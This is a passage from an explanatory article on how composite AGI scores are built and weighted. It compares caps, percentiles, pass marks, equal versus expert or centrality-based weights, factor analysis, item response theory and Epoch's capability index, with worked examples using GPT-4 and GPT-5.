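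Hendrycks and colleagues' framework has the same effect because it limits each domain to ten points. In mathematics, a system can reach that limit without going beyond multivariable calculus, undergraduate probability, and algebra and geometry from school competitions, and harder mathematics adds nothing to its score.

Without a cap, the mathematics score could outweigh the other domains. If a later model matched GPT-5's profile except for scoring 500% in mathematics, or five times the human standard on some open-ended scale, its average would rise from 57% to 97%, even though it would still have no long-term memory storage. That result would be absurd for a definition of AGI based on breadth.

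The cap hides progress beyond the human score. The optimality gap, a related Atari measure, counts only how far a system falls short of that score. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that such a measure does not reward all forms of progress on all tasks. The *Agent57* paper itself says that a capped score of 100% does not mark the end of Atari research, since all the agents were still far from the best possible play in some games.

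This is a reason to publish the uncapped results as well, but not to include them in the average. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, superintelligence, for AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains, and an AGI score capped at 100% can't measure progress towards it.

### Percentiles and whole points

A percentile is the share of a human sample that a system outperforms:

percentile = 100 × (people who do worse than the system) / (people in the sample)

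Scoring a system by the share of a human sample it outperforms works for tests in any unit, including reaction times, and caps the score at 100%. The score also depends on who is in the sample, which is why DeepMind's researchers specify their sample's education level.

The same rise in percentile can require different gains in ability. If human results follow a bell curve, most people are close to the middle, so a test-taker there can pass many others with a small improvement. Moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes an improvement of about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how spread out results are. Moving from the 89th to the 99th takes about 1.1 standard deviations, more than four times as much.

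Hendrycks and colleagues use pass marks to convert percentiles, accuracies, error rates and times into whole points, rather than adding percentiles directly. On induction, for example, the 50th and 89th percentiles both earn one point.

In speech recognition, a system earns two points if its word error rate on clear recordings is below the human rate of 5.83%, so a system with an error rate of 5.9% earns none. Visual perception has five tasks, including recognising objects and spotting what is wrong with a video. A system gets two points for mastering one task and four for mastering all five, so mastering four still earns two. GPT-5 got two points, so it could have mastered anywhere from one to four of the tasks.

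The points also represent very different amounts of ability. In mathematics, a system gets one point for calculating with numbers of up to five digits and another for advancing from basic calculus to a harder course that includes functions of several variables.

An advantage of pass marks is that the evaluator doesn't have to decide how many milliseconds of reaction time are worth a percentage point of accuracy. Across dozens of tests, some of the errors from rounding each result to a pass or a fail will cancel out. These errors matter more within a single domain, and a difference of one or two points between two systems' totals may reflect only which side of a pass mark each system fell on.

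### Who would score 100%

A scale whose top is human performance needs a reference person, and researchers have chosen very different people for the same games. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) replaces the usual human player with the human world record. It calls a system superhuman in a game only if the system beats that record, and classes scores below 1% on the record-based scale as failing.

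Hendrycks and colleagues' standard of a well-educated adult is less extreme, but still demanding. Full marks in induction require reaching the 90th percentile, which only about a tenth of the comparison population does, so at most about a tenth could score 100% overall. According to the paper, the top Advanced Placement grades it requires for general knowledge often correspond to about the 80th percentile or better among the students who take the exam.

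A system must generate short realistic videos, such as one of a bear catching a fish, to get all three of the test's points for visual generation. No person can do this unaided. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that people often need tools to express a complicated mental image, but they include the task as a proxy for imagination.

Critics object that most people would not meet demanding definitions of AGI, even though people are the standard example of general intelligence. A machine could match an ordinary adult in every respect and still fall well short of 100%, which would make AGI seem further away than it is. Others reply that the standard should be high because the discoveries and dangers that people associate with AGI depend on abilities that few humans have.

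Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede the complaint by distinguishing their "highly proficient" person from a typical graduate. That person is closer to an ideal combining many people's strengths. The standard is defensible, but it means a score of 57% can't be read as "57% of an educated adult". To support that reading, evaluators would have to give the whole test to a sample of adults and publish their totals.

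Lowering one pass mark would change GPT-5's total only slightly. If a median score earned full marks in induction, the model would gain at most two points, bringing its total to 59%. Lowering the standard across all the tests could have a larger effect, because many of them have their own pass marks.

### Dividing by the best model's score

An evaluator with no human data can use the best model as the top of the scale:

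scaled score = 100 × (model's result) / (highest result of any model on that test)

*EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) compares an Italian company's language model with seven others. It scales each benchmark separately, so that the best result becomes 100, and then averages the scaled results. This method is simple, but it makes each model's score depend on which other models are in the comparison.

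An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Model A scores 80 and 40 on two tests, and model B scores 60 on both. The evaluator then adds model C, which scores 20 and 100.

| | Raw results | Scaled average before C | Scaled average after C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 and 40 | 0.833 | 0.700 |
| B | 60 and 60 | **0.875** | 0.675 |
| C | 20 and 100 | – | 0.625 |

B leads A until C is added, and then A leads B, although neither model's raw scores have changed. C raises the top score on the second test from 60 to 100, so B's 20-point advantage there shrinks from 0.33 to 0.20 after scaling. A's 20-point advantage on the first test is still worth 0.25. All three models have the same raw average, 60, so the ranking comes entirely from the scaling.

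The results in the EngGPT2 report show how much a score can depend on the comparison group. On the eight benchmarks the report uses for its average, EngGPT2 scores 76% when the group includes four larger models. With the same answers, it scores 96% when the group includes only the three other models of comparable size. EngGPT2 and those three models stay in the same order either way, so adding models does not always cause a reversal.

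Missing results can also make averages hard to compare. Ciarfaglia and colleagues leave them out, so two models' averages can cover different tests. Gemma-2-9b, which has no result for the programming test HumanEval, averages 53%, while Llama-3.1-8B averages 56%. On the seven benchmarks with results for both models, they tie at 53%.

*The Arcade Learning Environment* discusses a similar method, which gives the worst system a score of 0 and the best a score of 1. It warns that such a score doesn't show how good the best system is. In the game Venture, one learning method scored 1 even though no system came close to human performance. The paper recommends using this kind of score only alongside others.

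Adding a system can also change the order of two others when systems are ranked by how often they beat one another. *Better than Average* (2021) shows this for the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each system's strength from such comparisons. The researchers found no cases in their own data when they used more than ten test items. They link the weakness to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can always satisfy a few reasonable conditions. One of these is that the order of two options should not depend on the others.

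Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Arrow* that the conflict disappears when the rankings follow certain patterns. In one such pattern, the models can be arranged in a line so that, on each measure, results get worse with distance from that measure's best model. An evaluator has to check case by case whether real benchmarks fit these patterns.

Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only the rank order of the systems. A scale with a fixed zero and a fixed top also uses the size of the differences between them. One system's result on such a scale does not affect another's. Hendrycks and colleagues' pass marks work this way, so GPT-5's score stays at 57% whatever models come later, as long as the marks do not change.

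## Setting weights by judgement, from equal shares to ranked importance

Once every domain is on the same scale, the evaluator must decide how much each one counts. Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten domains 10%. Reynolds, of Humber Polytechnic and the University of Toronto, thinks the more important abilities should count for more. Both positions are judgements about what matters. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building scores such as country rankings, describes all weights as "essentially value judgements", even when a statistical method produced them.

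### The case for equal shares

Equal shares favour breadth. With ten equally weighted domains, a system that is perfect in three and scores zero in the rest gets 30% overall. If those three domains carried 60% of the weight, the same system would get 60%. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by the versatility of an educated adult, so they have good reason to limit how much a few strengths can add to the score.

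Equal weights are also simple. Anyone can check the total with mental arithmetic, and a reader who disagrees with it knows what to change. According to the OECD handbook, most composite indicators use equal weights.

Equal weights are also hard to tune towards a wanted answer. Someone free to choose any weights could give GPT-5 a score of 0% by counting only long-term memory storage, or 100% by counting only mathematics and reading and writing. Equal weights remove that freedom, although the builder can still shift the score by splitting or merging domains. This matters most when the builder has a stake in the result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that a definition is less suitable as a public standard when its author profits from a particular verdict, though that doesn't make it false. A company that announced AGI using its own ten weights would have to defend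 each of them.

The handbook also warns that equal weighting still assigns weights, and implies that all the parts are worth the same. It can hide the fact that the builder had no evidence for any weights, or that the people involved couldn't agree.

### What equal weights are good at predicting

Psychologists have tested equal weights on problems where the right answer later became known. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared equal weights with weights fitted by regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best predict an outcome in a given set of data. He judged the fitted weights by how well they predicted new cases.

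Equal weights better predicted psychology students' first-year grades (a correlation of 0.60 against 0.57) and later faculty ratings of students (0.48 against 0.38). They did worse at distinguishing neurosis from psychosis in 861 psychiatric patients (0.34 against 0.46). In all three cases they did better than the average human judge.

Dawes attributes this to what other researchers had called a "flat maximum", meaning that weights close to the best ones produce almost the same predictions. Even quite different weights can produce similar rankings. If two measures X and Y are unrelated, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. Fitted weights are unstable in small samples, and Dawes says they need 15 or 20 cases per measure to outperform equal weights. Ten domains would therefore require 150 to 200 graded AI systems, but Hendrycks and colleagues have published grades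 for two.

An AGI score also lacks an outcome to predict, since nobody has an independent measure of how generally intelligent a system is. Dawes discusses a similar case, in which a university wants to admit students who will find fulfilment in their profession but can't measure that fulfilment. If the university knows which qualities probably help, it can score them on a common scale and add up the scores.

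The prediction studies do support equal weights, but only for ranking. Dawes defends equal weights for choosing the best candidates from a group, and relies on correlations because they reflect rank order so well. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no set of positive weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The studies don't help decide whether GPT-5 should score 57% or 64%, because that is a question about its absolute level.

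### Equal weights without equal influence

One of Dawes's examples shows how equal weights can count the same thing twice. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what mattered and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on its power to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers proposed equal ones. They found a bullet that was better than the existing one on all three measures, and the city adopted it.

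However, the experts' ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. The outcome satisfied everyone, but the supposedly equal weights gave one third to stopping power and two thirds to what was nearly a single quality.

The OECD handbook calls this double counting. It advises against automatically cutting the weight of every correlated pair. In one index of business technology, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but an evaluator could still decide that they measured different things and give each its own share of the weight.

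Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, show that equal weights can also have unequal effects when scores vary more in one area than another. In their example, a dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the variance of the publication scores (a measure of how spread out they are) is seven times that of each of the other two, and the three sets of scores are unrelated, publications account for 78% of the variation in the total.

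Making the spreads equal doesn't always solve the problem. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and neither is correlated with publications, teaching's squared correlation with the total is almost three times that of publications. A researcher in that department could reasonably complain that publishing counts for too little.

The same thing happens with the published AGI profiles. Memory storage carries 10% of the weight, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it, so it limits how high either total can go without contributing to the difference between them. Equal weights in this framework give each domain an equal share of the available points, but how much a domain affects a comparison depends on which systems are being compared.

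### Unequal weights inside the domains

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally, but not the abilities within them. Within reasoning, induction is worth four points and planning one. Within hearing, speech recognition is worth four and rhythm one. Speech recognition counts as much as deduction and theory of mind together.

Some of these differences come from how the tests are designed, as with the two versions of the induction puzzles. Others reflect a view of what matters, such as the understandable preference for transcribing speech over keeping a beat. But the argument from breadth, which supports giving domains equal weight, would support equal weights here too.

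The framework's ten domains contain 47 separately weighted parts. The table recalculates both scores for two other kinds of equality, using the published grades.

| What has equal weight | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The ten domains, with the published weights inside them | 27% | 57% |
| The ten domains, and also the parts inside each domain | 26% | 53% |
| All 47 parts, whichever domain they belong to | 27% | 54% |

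Hearing accounts for most of GPT-5's loss in the second row. The model earned its six hearing points from speech recognition and voice, and got nothing for speech sounds, rhythm or musical judgement. With equal weights for the five parts, its hearing score falls from 60% to 33%.

A builder usually can't give equal weight to both the domains and the tests within them. In the third row, speed has ten parts and would make up 21% of the score, while long-term memory retrieval has two and would make up 4%, although this row seems the most even-handed. The OECD handbook describes the same effect in country rankings, where weighting each measure equally favours the group with the most measures.

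### Asking people to rank importance

An evaluator who rejects equal shares can ask a panel of experts for weights. In the budget allocation method, each expert divides 100 points among the items, and the evaluator averages the answers. The handbook recommends this for at most 10 or 12 items, because experts find longer lists stressful and start to contradict themselves. The method could therefore work for ten domains but not for 47 parts.

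The handbook recommends choosing panel members who know the whole subject, so a biodiversity index needs experts on biodiversity, not on birds. By the same logic, a panel of computer vision researchers would be a poor choice for weighting an AGI score. For an index that combines economic, social and environmental goals, the handbook says ordinary voters are the right experts on the top-level weights, since choosing them is a political question.

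In the analytic hierarchy process, people instead compare two items at a time and rate how much more important one is on a scale from 1 to 9. Ten domains would need 45 comparisons. Nine could be enough to determine the weights, but the extra ones reveal contradictions, such as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

These methods can produce very different weights. The handbook applies them to an index of technological achievement with eight measures and 23 countries. The university measure has 13% of the weight under equal shares, 18% under budget allocation and 25% under paired comparisons. Finland ranks first under all three methods, but South Korea moves from fifth to fourth to second, and the Netherlands from sixth to eighth to eleventh.

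Experts may also give weight to what seems urgent instead of what is important. The handbook's example is an expert who gives ozone emissions more weight because governments have done too little about them. A panel weighting an AGI score could make the same mistake with long-term memory. GPT-5 conspicuously lacked it, but that doesn't show how large a part of general intelligence it is. If the panel changed the weights whenever a new weakness became urgent, scores from different years would no longer be comparable.

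### Reynolds's objection to equal weights

Reynolds regards equal weighting as a strong claim that needs evidence like any other. He compares a system that scores 90% in speed and 0% in memory storage with one that scores 90% in knowledge and 0% in speed. Each earns nine points from its two domains. But a slow system can still learn and reason given enough time, whereas a fast one that retains nothing can't build on its experience.

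Reynolds bases this on an idea from the philosophy of science, that some things in nature are clusters of properties that occur together because something keeps them together. The members of a species, for example, share many features because of common ancestry and reproduction. Reynolds thinks intelligence is a cluster of this kind, made up of abilities and the mechanisms that keep them working together under stress. An ability that supports the rest of the cluster is more central and should have more weight.

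He distinguishes three kinds of centrality:

- An ability has structural centrality if others are built on it. Storage is his example, because people need it to accumulate knowledge and skills.
- It has impact centrality if damaging it harms performance elsewhere. A large loss of reasoning would also affect mathematics, reading comprehension and planning.
- It has stabilising centrality if improving it makes the whole system more dependable. Better retrieval, for instance, reduces hallucinations.

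The same ability can rank differently on the three criteria. Speed may have a moderate impact, since losing it slows everything down, but other abilities aren't built on it and it doesn't make them last. Working memory might rank high on all three.

Measuring the second and third kinds would take experiments in which researchers weaken or strengthen one ability and see how the others change. They can't ethically do that to people's memories, and Reynolds considers it difficult or premature for AI systems. He therefore proposes a "centrality prior", a starting set of weights based on existing evidence, which researchers would revise as they learned more.

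### The formula

The prior uses g-loadings, which measure how closely each ability goes with the general factor that human test scores share. *Modeling Individual Subtests of the WAIS IV with Multiple Latent Factors*, a study of a standard adult intelligence test, found such a factor in people aged 20 to 54, with large positive loadings for every part of the test. Reynolds combines the loadings with his own kind of structural judgement:

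weight = λ × (share of g-loadings) + (1 − λ) × (structural share)

An ability's share of g-loadings is its loading divided by the sum of the loadings for all ten domains. Its structural share measures how much the other abilities depend on it, as a fraction of the total. Each set of shares adds up to 1, and so do the final weights.

λ (lambda) controls how much the human test data count. Reynolds lets it vary from 0.6 to 0.9. In his view, a lower value would give too little credit to decades of factor analysis, and a higher one would give structure almost no influence. Suppose a domain had 5% of the g-loadings and a structural share of 20%. Its weight would be 11% with λ at 0.6 and 6.5% with λ at 0.9.

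Reynolds publishes ten final weights as an example, but not the two sets of shares used to calculate them. Other researchers can apply the weights, but they can't calculate how a system's score would change as λ varies.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5 under the example weights

The table applies the example weights to GPT-5. The last column shows how many points each domain adds or removes compared with equal shares.

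| Domain | Equal weight | Reynolds's weight | GPT-5's result | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 10% | 14% | 70% | +2.8 |
| General knowledge | 10% | 13% | 90% | +2.7 |
| Mathematics | 10% | 13% | 100% | +3.0 |
| Working memory | 10% | 12% | 40% | +0.8 |
| Reading and writing | 10% | 12% | 100% | +2.0 |
| Visual processing | 10% | 8% | 40% | −0.8 |
| Auditory processing | 10% | 8% | 60% | −1.2 |
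| Long-term memory storage | 10% | 7% | 0% | 0.0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 10% | 7% | 40% | −1.2 |
| Speed | 10% | 6% | 30% | −1.2 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **100%** | **57% → 63.9%** | **+6.9** |

GPT-4's score rises from 27% to 29.8%, but GPT-5's rises more, so the gap between them grows from 30 points to 34. The new weights shift 14 percentage points of the total weight from the bottom five domains in the table to the top five. GPT-5 averages 34% in the bottom five and 80% in the top five.

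Reynolds recommends publishing both scores. He considers equal weighting harmless if they differ by less than five points. If they differ by more than ten, he thinks the system's profile is uneven enough for the choice of weights to matter. GPT-4's scores differ by less than five points, and GPT-5's by between five and ten, a range for which he gives no verdict.

His sample of how a laboratory might report the result gives 58% for equal weights and 52–61% for the centrality prior. He doesn't say that the sample describes GPT-5, although 58% was the model's published score at the time. The example weights would give 65% for that earlier profile, above the sample range.

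### Less weight for the missing memory

Reynolds begins by complaining that equal weights penalise a lack of memory too little, but his example weights penalise it even less, because they cut storage from 10% to 7%. A system that scored zero on storage and full marks on everything else would get 90% under equal weights and 93% under Reynolds's.

The weights hardly reflect his contrast between memory and speed, either. A system loses seven points for having no storage and six for having no speed. Reynolds writes that 95% in speed wouldn't make up for 40% in storage, but 95% in speed adds 5.7 points, while the missing 60% in storage lowers the score by only 4.2. He also describes storage as central and hearing as peripheral, yet hearing has the higher weight.

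This is partly because Reynolds gives storage and retrieval separate domains, while his version of CHC theory treats them as one ability. Together they have 14% of his total weight, the same as reasoning and more than the 11% that each of nine equal domains would have.

This is a fair defence of the weights, but they still raise GPT-5's score. With storage and retrieval merged, GPT-5 scores 61% under equal weights and 63.9% under Reynolds's. The defence also doesn't help with storage by itself, the ability his opening argument is about.

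The formula could give storage more weight, but the permitted range of λ makes that difficult. If storage had 7% of the g-loadings, raising its final weight above 10% would take a structural share of more than 14.5% with λ at 0.6, or more than 37% with λ at 0.9. Anyone who believes memory is essential would have to give it a large structural share or reject the emphasis on human test data.

### Whether human g-loadings can justify weights for machines

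A g-loading describes differences between people. A test has a high loading if people who do well on it also tend to do well on the others. The statistic can't measure how people would do without the tested ability, because very few people in the samples lack it completely. Almost every healthy adult can remember what happened yesterday, so ordinary test data contain little information about the value of having that ability at all, which was the relevant question for GPT-5 because it had no storage.

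Normalising the loadings also keeps the weights fairly close together. If ten abilities had an average loading of 0.6 and ranged from 0.4 to 0.8, their shares would run from 6.7% to 13.3%, which is enough to rank the domains but not to make any one of them a requirement.

Reynolds acknowledges that g-loadings are correlations and don't show which abilities cause or support others. He uses them because the experiments he would prefer aren't available. He adds that the right weight for knowledge depends on people's ages and on the tests in the set. A knowledge test full of facts from one culture might need a weight below 13%, because it would penalise a system trained on other material.

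The structural half of the formula has a similar problem with machines. Reynolds writes that a system can't have durable knowledge without the ability to store information. That is true of people, who couldn't learn calculus without remembering last week's lesson. But GPT-5 scored 90% in general knowledge and 100% in mathematics with a score of 0% in storage, because its developers had built in the knowledge during training. The framework tests whether a system can learn from new experience, and GPT-5's knowledge didn't depend on that ability, even if one could call training a form of storage.

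Researchers can therefore use human data to propose weights for machines, but not to justify them. Reynolds largely accepts this. He calls his list illustrative, expects other teams to make different defensible choices, and wants to add a third term to the formula once experiments on AI systems can measure which abilities keep performance stable. Researchers could also estimate weights from AI test results, but that method has its own problems.

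### Testing whether abilities last

Reynolds has a second proposal that deals with missing memory more directly than his weights do. He objects to testing a system only once, since a good result may depend on a long conversation history or an external database. He suggests three indices, each running from 0 to 1:

- **Profile stability** measures whether a system's strengths and weaknesses keep the same pattern after a delay, a rewording of the questions or the loss of some tools.
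- **Durable learning** measures how much newly taught material the system retains after 24, 72 and 168 hours, in a fresh session without notes.
- **Error decay** measures whether it makes fewer mistakes over about five attempts at a task, with a penalty for getting worse along the way.

The first index measures only the pattern of results, so a system whose results all fell by half would still get a perfect score. Reynolds would therefore report the change in the average alongside the index.

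Reynolds multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so a single low score reduces the result more than it would in an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 average 0.67 but combine to 0.55. A system that forgot everything it had been taught would get zero for durable learning. Reynolds replaces zero with a tiny positive number, but the system's combined score still could not exceed about 0.01.

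Reynolds reports no measurements of real systems, and he says researchers need results from many models before they can tell what counts as a good value. He suggests, as an example, closer monitoring for any system that has a centrality-weighted score above 60% and combined stability above 0.75. GPT-5 would meet the first condition with its centrality-weighted score of 63.9%, but not with its equal-weight score of 57%. If its zero for storage carried over to the durable learning test, GPT-5 would fall far short of the second condition.

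## Deriving weights from data or from theory

Reynolds combined human test data with his own judgement. A researcher who has results from enough AI systems can instead calculate the weights from those results, using factor analysis or item response theory, which psychologists developed to study human test scores. A purely theoretical approach gives every possible task a weight according to how simple it is to describe.

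### Factor analysis

The simplest version of factor analysis, the method behind CHC theory, explains the correlations between tests by one shared factor:

result on a test = (loading × g) + remainder

Here g is the system's level on the shared factor, and the loading is how closely results on the test follow that factor. The remainder is everything specific to that test, including luck. Results are scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the equation holds and the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings.

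Suppose the correlations between three tests are 0.72 for writing and algebra, 0.63 for writing and coding, and 0.56 for algebra and coding. Loadings of 0.9 for writing, 0.8 for algebra and 0.7 for coding reproduce all three (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and so on). Weights proportional to the loadings would be 37.5%, 33.3% and 29.2%. Writing gets more weight than coding because it correlates more strongly with the other tests, not because anyone decided that it matters more.

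Many studies of AI use a closely related method, principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between systems. This sum, called the first component, captures about 76% of the variation in the example. It would capture 33% if the three tests were unrelated and 100% if they were perfectly correlated.

### Item response theory

Both methods work best on a table of results with few gaps. Tables of AI results have many, because developers try new models on new benchmarks and stop reporting the old ones. Item response theory handles gaps better because it estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. Livingston's *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory* explains that 50 people taking an exam can each answer a different set of questions and still get scores that account for the difficulty of those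 questions.

A common version of the equation is

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply success rises with ability. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes the resulting curve as S-shaped and notes that ability has no upper or lower limit in theory, though in practice it usually falls between −3 and +3.

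The table applies the equation to three invented tests.

| Ability | Easy test (b = 0, a = 1) | Hard test (b = 2, a = 1) | Hard test with a steep curve (b = 2, a = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% | under 1% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 95% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | over 99% |

For example, model A might score 88% on the easy test and model B 73% on the hard test (third column), with neither taking the other test. A has the higher raw percentage, but the table places A at 2 and B at 3. The researcher can work this out only if other models have taken both tests, because only their results can show how much harder the hard test is.

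The steep test separates models with abilities between 1 and 3 very well but is almost useless for other models. A test with a flatter curve gives less precise information over a wider range.

### How Epoch merges its benchmarks

The research organisation Epoch AI uses a version of this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the mathematics. They use the same S-shaped curve but apply it to whole benchmarks, because results for individual questions are often unavailable:

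expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which is equivalent to discrimination. A model with a single C can therefore score very differently on different benchmarks. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 mini an ECI of 142 and lists its scores as 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

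The paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It leaves out models with results on fewer than four benchmarks. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. This usually takes a few seconds at most.

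Nobody at Epoch sets a weight for each benchmark, but the equation implies one. If the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes stay fixed, a small change in a model's score on one benchmark moves its capability estimate in proportion to

α × p × (1 − p)

where p is the score the curve predicts. This is largest at 50%. A benchmark on which the model should score 95% has about a fifth as much influence as one with the same slope on which it should score 50%. The weights therefore differ from model to model. An old, easy benchmark can matter a great deal for a weak model and hardly at all for a strong one, whereas each of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains counts for 10% whichever system they grade.

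Estimates also become less certain when a model has nearly mastered a benchmark. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* shows this with a toy model that estimates a system's ECI from a single benchmark. A score of 95% gives an ECI of 176, with an uncertainty of 4 points. The uncertainty is only 0.75 points for a lower score that gives an ECI of about 162. Estimates for very hard benchmarks can also be unreliable. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models have done well on them yet.

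In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. Zvi writes in *AI #195* that the later GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable on the ECI but trails it by three points on an index from Artificial Analysis, another organisation that tests models.

A copy of Epoch AI's page *GPT-5.2* puts the best score at 173. Epoch recalculates all the scores together when new results arrive, so a model's score can change slightly even if its own results have not. A one-point difference is small compared with the usual uncertainty. For example, OpenAI's o3 has a score of 147, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, which overlaps with the interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

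### Why no ECI score means AGI

The equation depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties and halving all the slopes also leaves them unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine the scale's zero or unit, and someone has to choose them.

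Ho and colleagues give WinoGrande, an older benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. For the public index, Epoch rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. If Epoch had set those two scores to 100 and 200 instead, Fable 5.2 would score 320 and GPT-6 Astra 295.

Such a change would not affect the ratio between gaps. Fable's lead over GPT-5 is 1.2 times GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24 points against 20), and it would be whichever two numbers Epoch picked. But it makes no sense to call a model that scores 174 "16% more capable" than one that scores 150. The index also has no maximum, so it has no equivalent of Hendrycks and colleagues' 100%.

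To mark AGI on the scale, Epoch would need an outside standard. It could score people on the same benchmarks, but the tasks that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for models. An adult who easily solved simple visual puzzles but no FrontierMath problems might not fit any point on the scale well.

Ho and colleagues try another outside standard, the time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. That gives index gains some practical meaning, though the researchers call such interpretations fairly speculative. Anyone using the time horizon to define AGI would still have to choose how long the tasks must be.

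### Whether AI systems have a general factor

Using a single capability number assumes that results on different tests largely rise and fall together. In people, they do so moderately. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component usually captures 40–60% of the variation in a set of cognitive tests.

Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in language models in 2024. Krakauer reports that they studied 591 models on 12 benchmarks, grouped into four broad abilities. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well data fit a structure specified in advance. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. They preferred to call it general achievement rather than general intelligence because the results looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to reason about new problems.

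Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, wanted to know whether the factor had changed over time. He compiled a table of published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but more than half the entries were missing. His main analysis covered the 19 models with results on all five core benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science).

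| Models | Number of models | Number of benchmarks | Variation captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with complete results | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same, with the time trend removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Released March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| Released April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| Released from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

The first figure exaggerates how closely the abilities are linked, because later models are better at nearly everything. This produces correlations even between unrelated skills, just as shoe size and vocabulary go together in children of different ages. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model scored above or below it. The share fell to 77%, which is still high by human standards. However, his five benchmarks cover a much narrower range of abilities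 than a typical set of human tests, and none of them measures hearing or memory for new experiences.

The "fall" in the title is mainly the drop from 92% to 77% between the two groups of seven models. Krakauer attributes it to companies specialising, for instance by training models to write code or to reason at length before answering. His tests against randomly shuffled data give strong evidence of a general factor in each group, but they don't test whether the difference between the groups could be due to chance. A separate analysis finds a break in early 2024, but it compares sets of models that overlap almost completely, and Krakauer warns that it can fail to distinguish a trend over time from a change in structure.

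The benchmarks may explain part of the drop. Average performance rose from 59% in the first group to 80% in the second, and models that all score close to full marks can't differ much. Small, accidental differences then have more effect on the correlations.

The 64% figure is weaker still because it comes from only four models and four benchmarks, too few for the same significance test. Krakauer sees signs of a second factor that separates long reasoning from broad recall, but it does not pass the test in any of his analyses. There is therefore fairly good evidence for a general factor up to September 2024, but only weak evidence that it has since broken up.

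### What a weaker factor would mean for a single score

With five tests, a first component that explains 92% of the variance corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.90, which means two typical tests share 81% of their variation. A first component that explains 77% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71, and the shared variation falls to 50%. When tests share as much as 81%, most reasonable weights put models in nearly the same order. As the overlap shrinks, two models with the same total can have quite different strengths, and the rankings depend more on the choice of weights.

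A weaker factor would be a bigger problem for Epoch than for Hendrycks and colleagues, because the ECI depends on there being a common capability to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by a list of ten abilities, and could require all ten even if they were unrelated. Their average would still show how much of the list a system had mastered.

A factor can also stay strong but change direction, so that the tests contribute in different proportions. Adding the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 to the five-benchmark analysis rotated the first component by 6.4 degrees. The cosine of that angle is 0.994, so the old and new weights were almost identical, though Krakauer treats the rotation as his most consequential result.

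His loadings on the five benchmarks were also nearly equal, from 0.44 to 0.46. Converted to shares of a total, they would give each benchmark between 19% and 21%. These weights are very close to the equal weights Dawes recommended, which don't require this calculation.

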